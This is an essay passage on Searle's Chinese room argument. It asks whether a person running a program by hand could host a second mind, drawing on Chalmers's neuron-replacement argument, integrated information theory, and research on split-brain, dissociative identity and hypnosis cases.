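Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are now the programs closest to Searle's. Such a model contains a great many fixed numbers, called parameters, and produces text one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. For each word-piece, it multiplies nearly every parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) uses this estimate, which leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text.

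For a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the calculation is:

2 × 7,000,000,000 = 14,000,000,000 operations per word-piece

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at one operation a second, without sleep, the operator would need about 440 years to produce a single word-piece. An answer of 30 word-pieces would take him more than 13,000 years, not counting the time he needed to process the question. These estimates are optimistic, because few people can multiply two long numbers in a second. Memorising the parameters, at one a second, would take about 220 years. A computer that performs a trillion operations a second would produce a word-piece in about a hundredth of a second.

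Nobody will ever carry out the internalised version with a program like this. Successive generations could share the work if they wrote everything down, but then the program would no longer be running in one person's head. A cleverly written program might need far fewer steps, but nobody has shown that a program one person could run in a lifetime could pass for a native speaker.

Searle can reply that he wasn't predicting what an actual person could do. We can imagine an operator who lives for a million years, or who thinks a billion times faster than we do. Speed then matters only if a slow process can't produce a mind even when it follows all the right steps.

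According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act is not practically intelligent, however complex it is. Steven Pinker compared Searle's Chinese room to an example by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room and sees no light. Light does consist of electromagnetic waves, but the hand moves far too slowly to produce visible ones. Pinker thought Searle had similarly slowed down the computations until we no longer recognise them as understanding.

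Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett and concluded that even extreme slowness does not rule out thought or consciousness. According to the encyclopedia, meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages.

Dennett's argument works best for a creature that has to escape from predators. The Chinese speaker in the operator's head would only have to answer letters, so his slowness wouldn't matter if his correspondents were willing to wait. Chalmers's definition also specifies which state must follow which, but not how soon. Hayes noted that a program that runs a thousand times more slowly than another may fail the Turing test for that reason alone, even though both compute the same thing. But failing for that reason would show only that the program answers slowly.

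The number of steps is a more serious problem than the time they take. An operator who made only one mistake in a million operations would be far more careful than any human clerk, yet he would make about 14,000 mistakes for every word-piece. Some would be harmless, such as a wrong last digit in one of billions of products. But a misplaced decimal point could spoil the answer, and if this happened often enough, he would not be running the program even by a generous standard. To grant step 2, we have to imagine a person who has a vast memory, lives a very long time and almost never makes a mistake.

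## What theories of mind imply about a second subject

Suppose a person ran the program by hand without a mistake. Whether anyone else would be thinking in his head depends on what it takes to produce a mind, and he can't learn that by following the rules. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several answers. One implies that the right program would give him a second subject, and the others give reasons to think it wouldn't.

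### A skull full of demons

Cole's argument about the porridge was conditional: if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it isn't the operator. In a book of 1996, Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, gave a reason to think that someone does. He starts with a Chinese speaker who is looking at a juicy red apple. Nobody doubts that she is a subject. He then changes what is inside her skull, a little at a time:

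1. A tiny agent, which Chalmers calls a demon, replaces one neuron. The demon waits for signals from the neighbouring neurons, works out what the missing neuron would have done, and stimulates its neighbours accordingly.
2. More demons replace more neurons, until the skull contains billions of demons who react to one another and to signals from the senses, and who set off the movements of her body. If they don't all fit, some can work outside the skull by radio.
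3. One demon takes over from two neighbours. He records the state of each missing neuron on a slip of paper, which he keeps where the neuron used to be. Other demons double up in the same way.
4. A single demon is left with billions of slips. He dashes around the skull and updates each one according to the slips near it and the signals from the senses.
5. The demon gradually memorises the rules and the slips, until he does everything in his head.

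Step 4 is Searle's room moved into a skull, and step 5 is the internalised version. Chalmers credits Haugeland with suggesting in 1980 that the man in the room is like a demon running around inside a skull. He also mentions that in 1981 Douglas Hofstadter outlined a similar series of cases between a brain and the room.

The speaker behaves the same way at every step. If someone asks her in Chinese what she sees, she says she sees a red apple. If she no longer sees anything red by step 5, at which step did the experience stop?

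In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) considers a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) If all experience stopped at one particular replacement, somebody could switch a whole field of experience on and off by putting that neuron back and taking it out again. Chalmers found this very implausible, because no known fundamental law has such a jump in it, and any point for the jump, such as 25 or 50 per cent of the neurons, would be arbitrary.

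The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is about halfway through the replacements and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He says his head is throbbing but feels only a very mild twinge. Joe is conscious and rational, and his brain functions as well as ever, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and cannot find out. Chalmers argues that we know of no case like this and have good reason not to expect one.

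Chalmers thought a further version of the argument was more powerful. Suppose the speaker keeps her neurons but also has a backup circuit of demons that does the same job as one part of her brain, and a switch that determines which of the two is in use. If the demons produced no experience of red, or a different one, the apple would look different to her whenever someone flipped the switch. She would never notice, because the switch makes no difference to how the rest of her brain responds. He found it much more plausible that her experience stays the same.

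If so, it also stays the same through all five steps. She still sees red at the end, when she is in the memory of a demon who may not know Chinese and may never have seen an apple.

### Same organisation, same experience

The argument defends a premise that Chalmers calls the principle of organisational invariance:

*If a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, in fine enough detail, has experiences of exactly the same kind.*

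A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on the parts' earlier states and on the input. What the parts are made of doesn't matter. "Fine enough" means detailed enough to determine what the system would do in any situation, and Chalmers expects that for a brain the level of neurons will suffice. On his definition of running a program, a system that runs a neuron-by-neuron copy of the speaker's brain has the same functional organisation as her brain. The principle then implies that anyone who runs that program produces her experiences.

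The demon's own ignorance is then irrelevant. The slips of paper affect one another as the neurons did, and he only passes the effects along. Chalmers calls him "a kind of causal facilitator" and thinks a simple look-up table could do his job. None of the billions of demons at step 2 saw the apple either. Anyone who thought the speaker still saw it then has no reason to think otherwise when one demon takes over all their work. In the letter about pizza in The New York Review of Books, Dennett likewise called it a mistake to deny that a whole system understands Chinese because none of its parts does.

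Long before Chalmers, critics had described systems that seem to refute the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Davis gave a talk in 1974 about a giant robot with telephone lines and offices full of staff in place of nerves. If the clerks put through the right calls, the principle implies that the robot would be in pain. In 1978 Block imagined that everyone in China had a list of numbers to ring whenever their own phone rang. Even if nobody spoke, the pattern of calls would match the pattern of firing in the brain of someone in pain. It is hard to believe that the country would then be in pain if none of its citizens felt it.

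Chalmers answers that it is equally hard to believe this of 100 billion neurons, yet it is true of them. Leibniz raised a similar doubt about machines. He wrote that if we could enlarge a thinking machine and walk around in it as in a mill, we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. The encyclopedia points out that a tour of an enlarged brain would be no more helpful, since we would see only squirts of chemicals. So our failure to see how the slips could produce an experience is a poor reason to think that they don't.

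The case of Joe is less decisive than it looks. Suppose that experience depends on living neurons, while what a person says and judges depends on organisation. Then a person's judgements about their experience would be wrong in the way Joe's are in hardly any other case, because every rational being we have met has a brain made of neurons. We should therefore expect to know of no such case, whether experience depends on neurons or on organisation. The switch is also less decisive than it looks. Someone who rejects the principle will agree that the speaker notices nothing, in the sense of reacting differently, because the set-up prevents any different reaction. Chalmers concedes that an opponent can still reject the principle. He claims only that doing so is less plausible than one might have thought, and I think it is very implausible only to someone who finds Joe quite hard to believe in.

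Another objection is that no program could copy a brain exactly, because a neuron's state may vary continuously while a program has a finite number of states. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy. If random fluctuations blur a neuron's state at the tenth decimal place, a program accurate to the twentieth leaves out nothing the brain could reliably use. The program might not behave exactly as the speaker would have on a given occasion, but its behavior would still be something she could have done.

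The argument is also limited to programs that copy the brain of someone who was already conscious. Schank's program copied nobody's brain, and no series of small replacements leads from a Chinese speaker to a set of rules about restaurants. Chalmers calls the copied brain "the thin end of the wedge". If even one program can support an independent mind when a man runs it by hand, Searle was wrong that no program can. Which other programs could do so remains an open question.

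### What brains can do

Searle rejects the principle because he thinks that what a mind is made of matters. In 1980 he held that only brains, and machines with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains", could think. He argued that the brain's causal features produce human mental states, and that it follows trivially that anything else that produces such states must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Thirty years later, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he said that computationalism leaves out the brain's specific biological powers, because describing two systems as running the same program doesn't specify what they are made of.

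The trivial consequence excludes very little. Anything that flies must match a bird's power to fly, but an aeroplane does that without feathers. To exclude the demon's slips, Searle has to say which of the brain's features give it the power to produce a mind. If its organisation does, the slips have that power too. Searle was sure that organisation isn't enough, but his main reason was that a man could run the program without understanding Chinese. Someone who thinks the man might be hosting a second mind won't accept that reason.

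The internalised version also involves living tissue that can produce a mind, because the operator stores and changes every symbol with his own neurons. Searle would have to say that these neurons produce the operator's mind, but that his work on the symbols doesn't make them produce another.

Those who think understanding depends on the brain's biology can expect a person running a program by hand to have only one mind, and they may well be right. A man's stomach can digest food, but it doesn't digest a meal he describes on paper. Remembering a symbol might likewise involve none of the chemistry that produces understanding. But nobody knows what that chemistry is, so they can't show that the operator has only one mind.

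### Recipes and cakes

Searle's other argument is about meaning, or semantics. In the 1984 version that Chalmers discusses, a program consists only of syntax, and syntax can't supply meaning by itself. Since the thoughts in a mind do have meaning, Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough to produce a mind. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he wrote that it "follows immediately" from the formal nature of programs that a program by itself can't constitute a mind.

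Chalmers objects that the first premise is about programs, while the conclusion is about implementing them. He offers a parody. A recipe is only syntax, syntax can't make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The parody fails because the crumbly thing is the cake, a physical object made by following the recipe. Similarly, a program on a page has no meaning of its own, but a computer running it is a physical system in which some events cause others.

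The parody shows that the argument is invalid as it stands, but not that running a program can produce meaning. A cake recipe specifies flour, which helps to make the cake crumbly, and someone who followed only the recipe's pattern, with gravel for flour, would not get a cake. A program specifies no particular ingredient, so Searle can restate his point: whatever a program guarantees, it guarantees by its pattern of causes alone, and he denies that such a pattern is enough for meaning. Chalmers thinks that this is much less obvious than the claim that static symbols have no meaning of their own. They are again disagreeing about the principle of organisational invariance.

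Chalmers also separates Searle's conclusion that no program is sufficient for consciousness from his conclusion that no program is sufficient for meaning. Searle thought the first implies the second because he held that meaning requires consciousness. Others deny this link. If running the program produced experiences but not meaning, there would still be somebody else in the operator's head, to whom the Chinese characters felt meaningful although they were about nothing. To exclude every second subject, Searle therefore has to show that the program doesn't produce consciousness.

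### Apples, letters and planets

Harnad argues more specifically that the Chinese symbols lack grounding. A person who knows the word "apple" can find an apple in a bowl of fruit, peel it and say whether it is ripe, but the operator's rules connect the Chinese word only with other Chinese characters. In Harnad's view, a system's symbols have meaning for it only if they are grounded, which means the system can use its own senses and movements to recognise, sort, handle and describe the things the symbols stand for. He proposed a Total Turing Test, which a robot passes if it can do all this as well as a person can and also write letters like a person.

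A dictionary that pairs symbols with objects would not ground them, because someone would have to interpret the dictionary. Plugging a camera into a computer would probably not be enough either. Harnad expected that most of the processing in a grounded robot, as in a brain, would not be symbol manipulation.

If Harnad is right, a program that only exchanges letters does not produce anyone who understands them, whether a computer or a man runs it. But his requirement doesn't limit a body to one subject. The Chinese speaker with demons in her skull still has eyes and hands, and Chalmers allows the demon in the room to control a robot by receiving digital signals from its sensors and sending them to its motors. Harnad could accept that the robot and the demon inside it each had a mind, but he would say that the robot's mind did not come from the program alone.

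Someone who learns what apples are and then loses contact with them poses a problem for Harnad. Suppose the last demon has memorised everything, and an accident cuts the nerves from the speaker's eyes, ears and limbs. If the same accident had happened while she still had her own neurons, most of us would think she could still long for an apple. Harnad needs to explain why her word for "apple" would keep its meaning in that case but not when her thoughts depended on the demon's records. He could say that the records are only symbols and neurons are not, but then the missing connection to apples isn't what makes the difference.

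Harnad's other complaint is that people read the second mind into the symbols. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to Dyer, Harnad imagined an operator who memorises a simulation of the solar system and runs it in his head. An astronomer who knew the code could read off that Mars was moving, but nothing in the operator's head would be going around the sun. Simulated furnaces give no heat, and simulated aeroplanes don't fly, so Harnad asked why minds should have a "special dispensation". He suspected that minds seem different only because nobody can observe a thought except the person who has it, but quarks are unobservable too, and simulating them doesn't create any.

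Chalmers agrees about most of these cases. A simulated hurricane does not make anyone wet. However, a simulation of a system with a causal loop, in which A affects B and B affects A, does have a causal loop. He suggests that a simulated X is a real X exactly when being an X depends only on functional organisation. A hurricane also needs air moving at high speed, so a very slow arrangement of billiard balls with the same pattern of causes would not be one. Digestion needs particular chemicals. He thinks conscious experience needs only the organisation, and he bases this on the replacement argument. This gives an answer to Harnad's question about the special dispensation, but the answer depends on the case against Joe.

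In a debate he published with colleagues, Hayes made a simpler objection when he asked Harnad whether it was a fantasy to say that his Macintosh was running the word processor Word 4. A word processor exists only as a running program, but it isn't imaginary. Harnad could reply that it processes *words* only because people can read them. That is partly right, but a causal loop exists whether or not anyone interprets it.

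Harnad advised translating any program that tempts us to see a mind in it into a code we don't know, and restoring the symbols' meaning only as far as they are connected with real things. This is a sensible precaution for people who are easily swayed by written messages. But a complete record of a Chinese woman's neurons firing would also be unreadable to us, and she would still be thinking. If the charge of projection succeeds, it removes one reason to believe in a second subject, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe there isn't one.

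### Subjects inside subjects

Searle's and Harnad's objections apply equally to a computer with no person inside it, but one of Putnam's proposals applies to the operator because he has a mind himself.

In 1967 Putnam suggested that a creature is in pain when it is in a certain functional state. This invites the question whether a swarm of bees could be in pain, over and above any pains of the bees. To prevent this, Putnam added a condition that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that have the required kind of organisation themselves. Read broadly, and extended from pain to minds in general, the condition is:

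*No subject has a part that is itself a subject.*

The operator is a subject. If a Chinese speaker existed in some part of him, such as the demon's supermemory, he would have a subject as a part. If instead he were a part of the Chinese speaker, because the speaker consists of his thinking, the speaker would have a subject as a part. The condition rules out both cases because it forbids a subject from having another subject as a part. Unlike the part-to-whole premise, it doesn't depend on what the operator understands, so it would rule out a second subject even if he spoke perfect Chinese.

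Block attacked Putnam's condition in 1978 with a thought experiment. In a distant region of space, intelligent creatures much smaller than an electron build tiny ships and fly them in formations that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. A human explorer settles there, eats the local food and breathes the local air. After some years, crewed ships have replaced all the matter in her body. Her neurons work as before, and she notices no change. By Putnam's condition she can no longer feel pain, because her parts now contain subjects. Block thought it absurd that she should stop having a mind for this reason.

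One could narrow the condition so that it forbids only subjects who do the work of neurons or of larger parts of a brain. Block noted that the ships change the explorer's microscopic physics but not the workings of her brain, so the narrower condition would let her count as having a mind and still exclude the Chinese speaker in the operator's head. But it has trouble with the first step of the replacement case. As soon as a conscious demon replaced one of the 100 billion neurons of the woman looking at the apple, her mind would disappear. If a look-up table then replaced the demon, her mind would return. Chalmers found this kind of sudden disappearance hard to believe, and here it depends on whether the stand-in for a single neuron has a mind of its own.

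### Only one winner

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, includes a rule of this kind. In the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it has integrated information, written Φ (phi). Φ roughly measures how much more the parts of a system constrain its past and future states together than they would separately. Parts of a brain have some Φ, and so do larger systems that include the brain. To avoid implying that every head contains many minds, the theory has an exclusion postulate, under which only the system with the highest Φ in a set of overlapping systems is conscious.

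If the neurons that produce the operator's mind overlap with those that carry out the Chinese program, integrated information theory's exclusion postulate implies that at most one of the two systems is conscious. If the operator's is, there is no second subject. The postulate doesn't apply if the two systems share no neurons, so a program that ran entirely in a separate region of his brain could still have its own subject, provided that region had enough Φ and the rest of the brain didn't absorb it into a larger system. Such a separation seems unlikely, because the operator follows the rules consciously.

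Under the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory, only the overlapping system with the highest Φ is conscious, and that need not be the operator. If the Chinese system had the higher Φ, the operator would have no experience, though he would still tell people in English that he was bored. If he is conscious, he can be certain that this is not the case, but the rest of us would have to measure Φ to find out.

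The theory also rejects the principle that the replacement argument relies on. It holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts affect one another, and its supporters think an ordinary digital computer could simulate a whole human brain and have almost no consciousness. Each demon's brain would probably be far more integrated within itself than with its neighbours, since it has few links to them. The demons would then be separate subjects, and the speaker would lose one neuron from her own system with every replacement until she ended up like Joe. Chalmers would count this against the theory, while its supporters accept that experience can change without any change in behaviour.

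Integrated information theory is controversial. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called it pseudoscience. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published a study in *Nature* that tested predictions of integrated information theory and a rival theory on 256 people. The researchers did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory had predicted while a person looks at an image. Some of its other predictions did better, and the rival theory also had failures. None of these measurements tested the exclusion postulate, so someone who uses that postulate to deny the second subject relies on one of the less tested parts of a disputed theory.

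Both the postulate and Putnam's condition also assume that subjects come in whole numbers. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson have argued that this assumption may be false. The processes behind consciousness are complicated and come in degrees, and we may always be able to count one subject per body only because of how animals like us happen to be built. If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, a man with a program in his head might be neither exactly one subject nor exactly two.

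### What the operator adds

Perlis complained that Searle could have used a computer in place of the man, and several of these theories support him. If minds need the chemistry of brains, or if symbols need a connection with the things they stand for, such as apples, then a program for writing letters produces no understanding in a machine. We can conclude this without asking anyone to memorise the program, and a man who ran it and reported that he understood nothing would add nothing to what we knew. If the principle of organisational invariance is true, his report is also irrelevant, because the Chinese speaker exists whatever he says.

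Putnam's condition and the exclusion postulate both rule out a second subject partly because the operator is conscious. It makes no difference what he experiences while he works or whether he understands the characters.

This help also weakens Searle's argument about computers. He wanted to infer from the man's failure to understand Chinese that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either. But a computer has no conscious person inside it. If the man's presence is what prevents a second mind that understands Chinese, his case doesn't show that the computer would lack one.

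## Evidence from human beings: divided minds and a laboratory test

None of these theories has won general agreement, so it makes sense to look for evidence of a second subject in real people. Some people who have had brain surgery for epilepsy, some psychiatric patients and some people under hypnosis behave as though one part of them knew things that another part did not. If any of them do contain two subjects, a second mind in the operator's head is less far-fetched than Harnad thought, though it wouldn't follow that a person could produce one by following rules. The psychologist Christian Kaernbach came closer to testing that when he had people memorise rules for symbols and looked for hidden understanding in their reaction times.

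### Two hands, two answers

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between them. After the operation, called a callosotomy, most patients walk, talk and behave much as they did before. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing these "split-brain" patients with methods that send information to one hemisphere at a time.

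Whatever a person sees to the left of the point he is looking at goes to his right hemisphere, which controls his left hand. Whatever he sees to the right goes to his left hemisphere, which controls his right hand and, in most people, speech. Normally the hemispheres share this information through the corpus callosum.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a classic example. An experimenter shows a patient the word "hot" on the left and the word "dog" on the right. The patient says he saw only "dog", but when asked to draw with his left hand what he saw, he draws a fire. Each hemisphere has read its own word correctly, but the patient never reports "hot dog".

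In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage boy known as P.S. They showed his left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, so he gave a false reason for his left hand's choice, apparently in good faith.

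*The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (Pinto, de Haan and Lamme, 2017) describes and challenges the classical view that the left hemisphere is conscious independently of the right. If this view is correct, then when the patient says he didn't see "hot", a second subject in his skull has just read it. He would be sincere, and right about himself, but unable to find the second subject's thoughts. Of the human evidence, this case comes closest to what Searle's critics say about the operator.

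The experiments can be interpreted in other ways. The right hemisphere might read the word and guide the hand unconsciously, as other parts of the brain keep us upright while we think about something else. But the patient drew the fire in response to a spoken request, and we would usually take a sensible response to a request as a sign of consciousness. Alternatively, there may be one subject who can no longer bring together what he knows. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) points out that each hemisphere has its own perceptions, memories and intentions after the operation, but that the hemispheres still interact. It leaves open whether the patient is one psychological being or two who share a body, a face and a voice.

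Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception but leaves a single conscious subject. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the whole corpus callosum was gone. As in earlier studies, neither patient could compare something on the left with something on the right. But both could report, with either hand or aloud, that something had appeared anywhere in their field of vision. This contradicts the textbook account, which says that such patients can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in words. The two patients also did much better than chance at saying what had appeared and where.

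One difficulty is that both patients had their operations decades earlier, and as the magazine Discover noted, their brains may since have found new ways to pass information between the hemispheres. Another is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from what the other makes the body do. Gazzaniga observed this in the 1960s, when he flashed a red or green light to a patient's right hemisphere and asked for the colour. The left hemisphere could only guess. If the patient guessed wrong aloud, the right hemisphere heard the mistake and made him frown and shake his head, and he then corrected himself. A frown can convey a simple answer but not a detailed shape, so cross-cueing might also explain why the two patients in 2017 could report single objects but couldn't compare them.

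Split-brain patients may seem unified because two subjects coordinate through cross-cueing, or because, as Pinto and colleagues argue, each patient has only one subject. Researchers on both sides accept that the evidence so far doesn't decide between these views, so Searle's critics can cite the patients as a possible case of two subjects in one head, but not an established one.

### A centimetre of fibres

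In 2025 a new group of patients let researchers study how much of the corpus callosum a person needs. According to UC Santa Barbara, a surgeon meant to cut all of it in one patient but had to stop because an artery was becoming congested. About a centimetre of fibres remained in the splenium, at the back of the corpus callosum.

Bekir and colleagues compared this man with three patients who had no corpus callosum left. They examined him first about six years after his operation and again more than a year later, and the others between 6 and 34 months after theirs. Each of the five bedside tests had one version that a single hemisphere could manage and another that needed both:

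- The patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up on one side.
- The experimenter touched a finger, and the patient, who couldn't see, showed the place on the same hand or on the other one.
- The patient felt an object such as a spoon or a pair of scissors with one hand and named it.
- The patient copied patterns with coloured cubes, using one hand at a time.
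- The patient closed his or her eyes and made a gesture on request, such as a thumbs-up, with the left or the right hand.

A patient who failed the last test with the left hand might simply have had trouble moving it, so the experimenters also asked patients to copy gestures they could see.

The splenium carries mainly visual information, so Bekir and colleagues expected the man with the remaining fibres to pass only the visual test. He passed all the tests, as if his corpus callosum were intact, while the other three patients showed the usual signs of disconnection. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, reached a similar conclusion from brain scans of the new patients.

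This was a single man, and his brain had had years to reorganise itself. The tests were also short. With five objects and a 20 per cent chance of guessing each, the probability of naming at least three correctly by luck is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The researchers counted a result as better than chance only if this probability was below 0.05. A patient who named three of the five objects in her left hand would therefore have counted as guessing. Tests like these can reveal a severe breakdown in communication between the hemispheres but could miss a modest exchange of information.

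Bekir and colleagues also define "functional unity" by performance, as the ready sharing of information between hemispheres. But two clerks who told each other everything they saw would also share information readily, and they would still be two people. So the man's results show that a thin connection is enough for a brain to work as a unit. That makes it natural to count him as one subject, but it doesn't prove that he is.

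Even if a centimetre of fibres can keep a brain united, the operator's intact corpus callosum doesn't show that a second subject in his brain is unlikely, because a lack of nerve fibres was never supposed to separate him from the Chinese speaker. The patient's left hemisphere doesn't receive the word "hot", but would understand it immediately if it did. The operator receives every Chinese character and remembers it perfectly but has no idea what it means, so more fibres wouldn't help him.

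Split-brain patients are also a poor precedent for the critics. If such a patient is two subjects, each has a hemisphere that was already part of a living person's brain, with years of experience. The surgeon may have divided one mind into two, but nobody created a mind by carrying out a program.

### Blind and sighted states

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to have several personalities that take turns controlling the body. One personality often says it remembers nothing of what another has done. Searle's critics have mentioned the disorder more often than any other human case, beginning with Cole in 1984.

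Strasburger and Waldvogel (2015), in *Sight and blindness in the same person*, describe a patient whose personalities differed in a way that a machine could measure. According to SBS, the Australian broadcaster, the woman lost her sight after an accident when she was 20, and her doctors blamed brain damage. At 33 she began therapy for dissociative identity disorder, and four years later some of her personalities began to see, while others remained blind.

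The researchers recorded her visual evoked potentials, the brain's small electrical responses to a changing pattern, using electrodes on her scalp. The responses were normal and stable while a sighted personality was in control, and absent while a blind one was. She could switch between the two within seconds. Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues (2010), in *Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder*, had reported the same contrast earlier, when only one of her personalities had normal responses.

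Permanent damage to the visual system can't explain a blindness that comes and goes in seconds. NeuroLogica Blog (2026) adds that her sight faded over several months rather than vanishing at the moment of the accident, and describes the blindness as psychogenic, meaning caused by psychological stress. Strasburger and Waldvogel suggest that higher regions of her brain were blocking signals at an early stage of the visual pathway.

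The recordings are better evidence than her word alone, but people with normal sight can reduce their evoked potentials, and some can abolish them, by letting their eyes go out of focus. A missing response therefore doesn't prove that the patient's brain was blocking the signal. She might have done something similar without realising it.

Even if the brain was blocking the signal, there need not have been two subjects. Psychiatric Times' *Hidden in Plain Sight* discusses another patient with psychogenic blindness, who was blind in only two of the four quarters of her visual field. The response to patterns in the sighted part was about twice as strong as in the blind part. Nobody would conclude that a different person was seeing each part. If a brain can weaken its response to half of the visual field, it might also be able to switch off its response to the whole field for a while, with the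 subject staying the same.

A woman's brain activity also differs greatly between deep sleep and waking, and she is the same woman in both. To conclude that Strasburger and Waldvogel's patient had a second mind, we would need some reason to think that the blind personality kept having its own thoughts while a sighted one was in control. The recordings don't give us one, because they measured whichever personality was in control at the time. A second mind hosted by the operator would likewise have to think while the operator was awake and working.

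Dissociative identity disorder is controversial. On one theory, a child who can't escape abuse shuts the memories away, and these develop into separate personalities. On the other, patients learn from films, books and therapists' leading questions to think of themselves as several people. They can sincerely come to interpret their moods and memory lapses this way, so they need not be faking.

In 2003 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues in the Netherlands tested whether the personalities' memories were really separate. They studied 31 patients with dissociative identity disorder who said that one of their personalities knew nothing of what another had learned. Each patient learned a list of words as one personality, then switched to another. As the second personality, patients said they didn't remember the list, but memory tests showed that they had retained the words, much like people without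 the disorder. The patients may have been sincere, but their personalities' memories were less separate than they believed.

This counts against separate stores of memory, at least for lists of ordinary words. It doesn't quite count against separate subjects, since two subjects might share one store, and a proponent of the trauma theory would expect the barriers to protect painful memories, not neutral ones. Still, it removes one of the main reasons to believe in more than one subject, because the patients' ignorance was the most striking sign that somebody else had been there.

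### The hidden observer

Ernest Hilgard, a psychologist at Stanford University, came across a different kind of division during a classroom demonstration. He had hypnotised a blind student and told him that he would be deaf until he felt a hand on his shoulder. The student then ignored loud noises and questions. Hilgard quietly said that perhaps some part of the student could still hear, and that if so, a finger should rise. A finger rose, and the student, who still seemed to hear nothing, said he had felt it move and asked why.

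In experiments in the 1970s, Hilgard and his colleagues chose people who responded strongly to hypnosis and suggested to them that they would feel no pain. The volunteers then held a hand and forearm in icy water and reported little or no pain. Hilgard also told them that a hidden part of them might know what was really going on, and arranged a signal that let him speak to it. In many volunteers, though by no means all, the hidden part reported much more pain than the volunteer had just reported. Hilgard called this part the "hidden observer", but warned that the phrase was a metaphor and that he did not mean a second person with a life of its own.

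The Canadian psychologist Nicholas Spanos suspected that the hidden observer existed because Hilgard had told people to expect one. In 1980 he and Erin Hewitt repeated the experiment with two sets of instructions. They told some volunteers, as Hilgard had, that the hidden part would be more aware of the pain than the hypnotised part, and told others that it would be less aware. The hidden part reported more pain than the hypnotised part in the first group and less in the second. Spanos concluded that the volunteers were working out what the experimenter wanted and acting accordingly, often without meaning to deceive.

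If the hidden part's reports match whatever the instructions lead people to expect, we can't use them to tell whether anything was there before the experimenter asked. Hilgard's defenders could reply that his volunteers were unusually open to suggestion, so we should expect a suggestion to change their answers. That is fair, and his volunteers may have registered the pain somewhere even if Spanos could get others to deny it, but the reports still aren't evidence that they did.

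Spanos's finding seems to show that instructions alone can produce a second personality, but it doesn't support the second subject. His volunteers understood their instructions and knew what a hidden observer was supposed to be like, much as the novelist knows her characters. The operator's instructions never mention a Chinese speaker, so he couldn't act the part.

### What causes a second personality?

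In his published debate with Harnad and others, Hayes insisted that comparing the operator to a split personality wasn't science fiction, because psychiatrists recognised rival personalities in one body as "rare but possible". Harnad objected that the normal cause is childhood abuse, not memorising rules. Hayes replied that nobody has evidence about what memorising such a program would do.

A good deal of ordinary experience supports Harnad. Before electronic computers, astronomical observatories and armies employed people to do long calculations by fixed rules, sometimes for years, and nobody seems to have noticed a second personality emerging in any of them. But these clerks were computing orbits and the paths of shells, and a computationalist wouldn't expect that work to produce a mind on paper, in a machine or in a clerk. Their experience shows that following rules doesn't generally give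 people a second mind, which Hayes could accept.

Hayes is right that we have no evidence about a person who has memorised a program for open conversation. But this also means the clinical cases don't support his own description, because we don't know whether a man with a Chinese program in his head would behave like the patients who behave like several people.

Harnad identifies abuse as the disorder's normal cause, but that doesn't rule out other causes. Psychiatrists also disagree about whether abuse causes the disorder at all. If suggestion causes it instead, Harnad named the wrong cause, but that wouldn't help Hayes's case, because a personality that a patient has learned to act out is a poor model for a Chinese speaker whom the operator has never heard of.

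More importantly, whether trauma can divide a person's mind has little to do with whether a program can produce a second one. The rival personalities would consist of the patient's own feelings, habits and memories, and would speak languages the patient had learned. The Chinese speaker isn't supposed to be a fragment of the operator, since his memories and language would come from the program's data.

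The operator also differs in structure from all of these people, because the operator would knowingly be carrying out the steps of somebody else's thinking. In a split-brain patient, each hemisphere does its own work, and the right could go on reading while the left thought about something else. In dissociative identity disorder, the personalities take turns. Hilgard's hidden observer, if there is one, only watches.

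The patients' cases can't show whether Penrose was right that the operator would notice a second mind. P.S. didn't know why his left hand had chosen the shovel because his left hemisphere had no information about the snow, whereas the operator carries out every step himself. People who follow rules for symbols without knowing what the symbols mean would be a closer comparison.

### Arithmetic in letters

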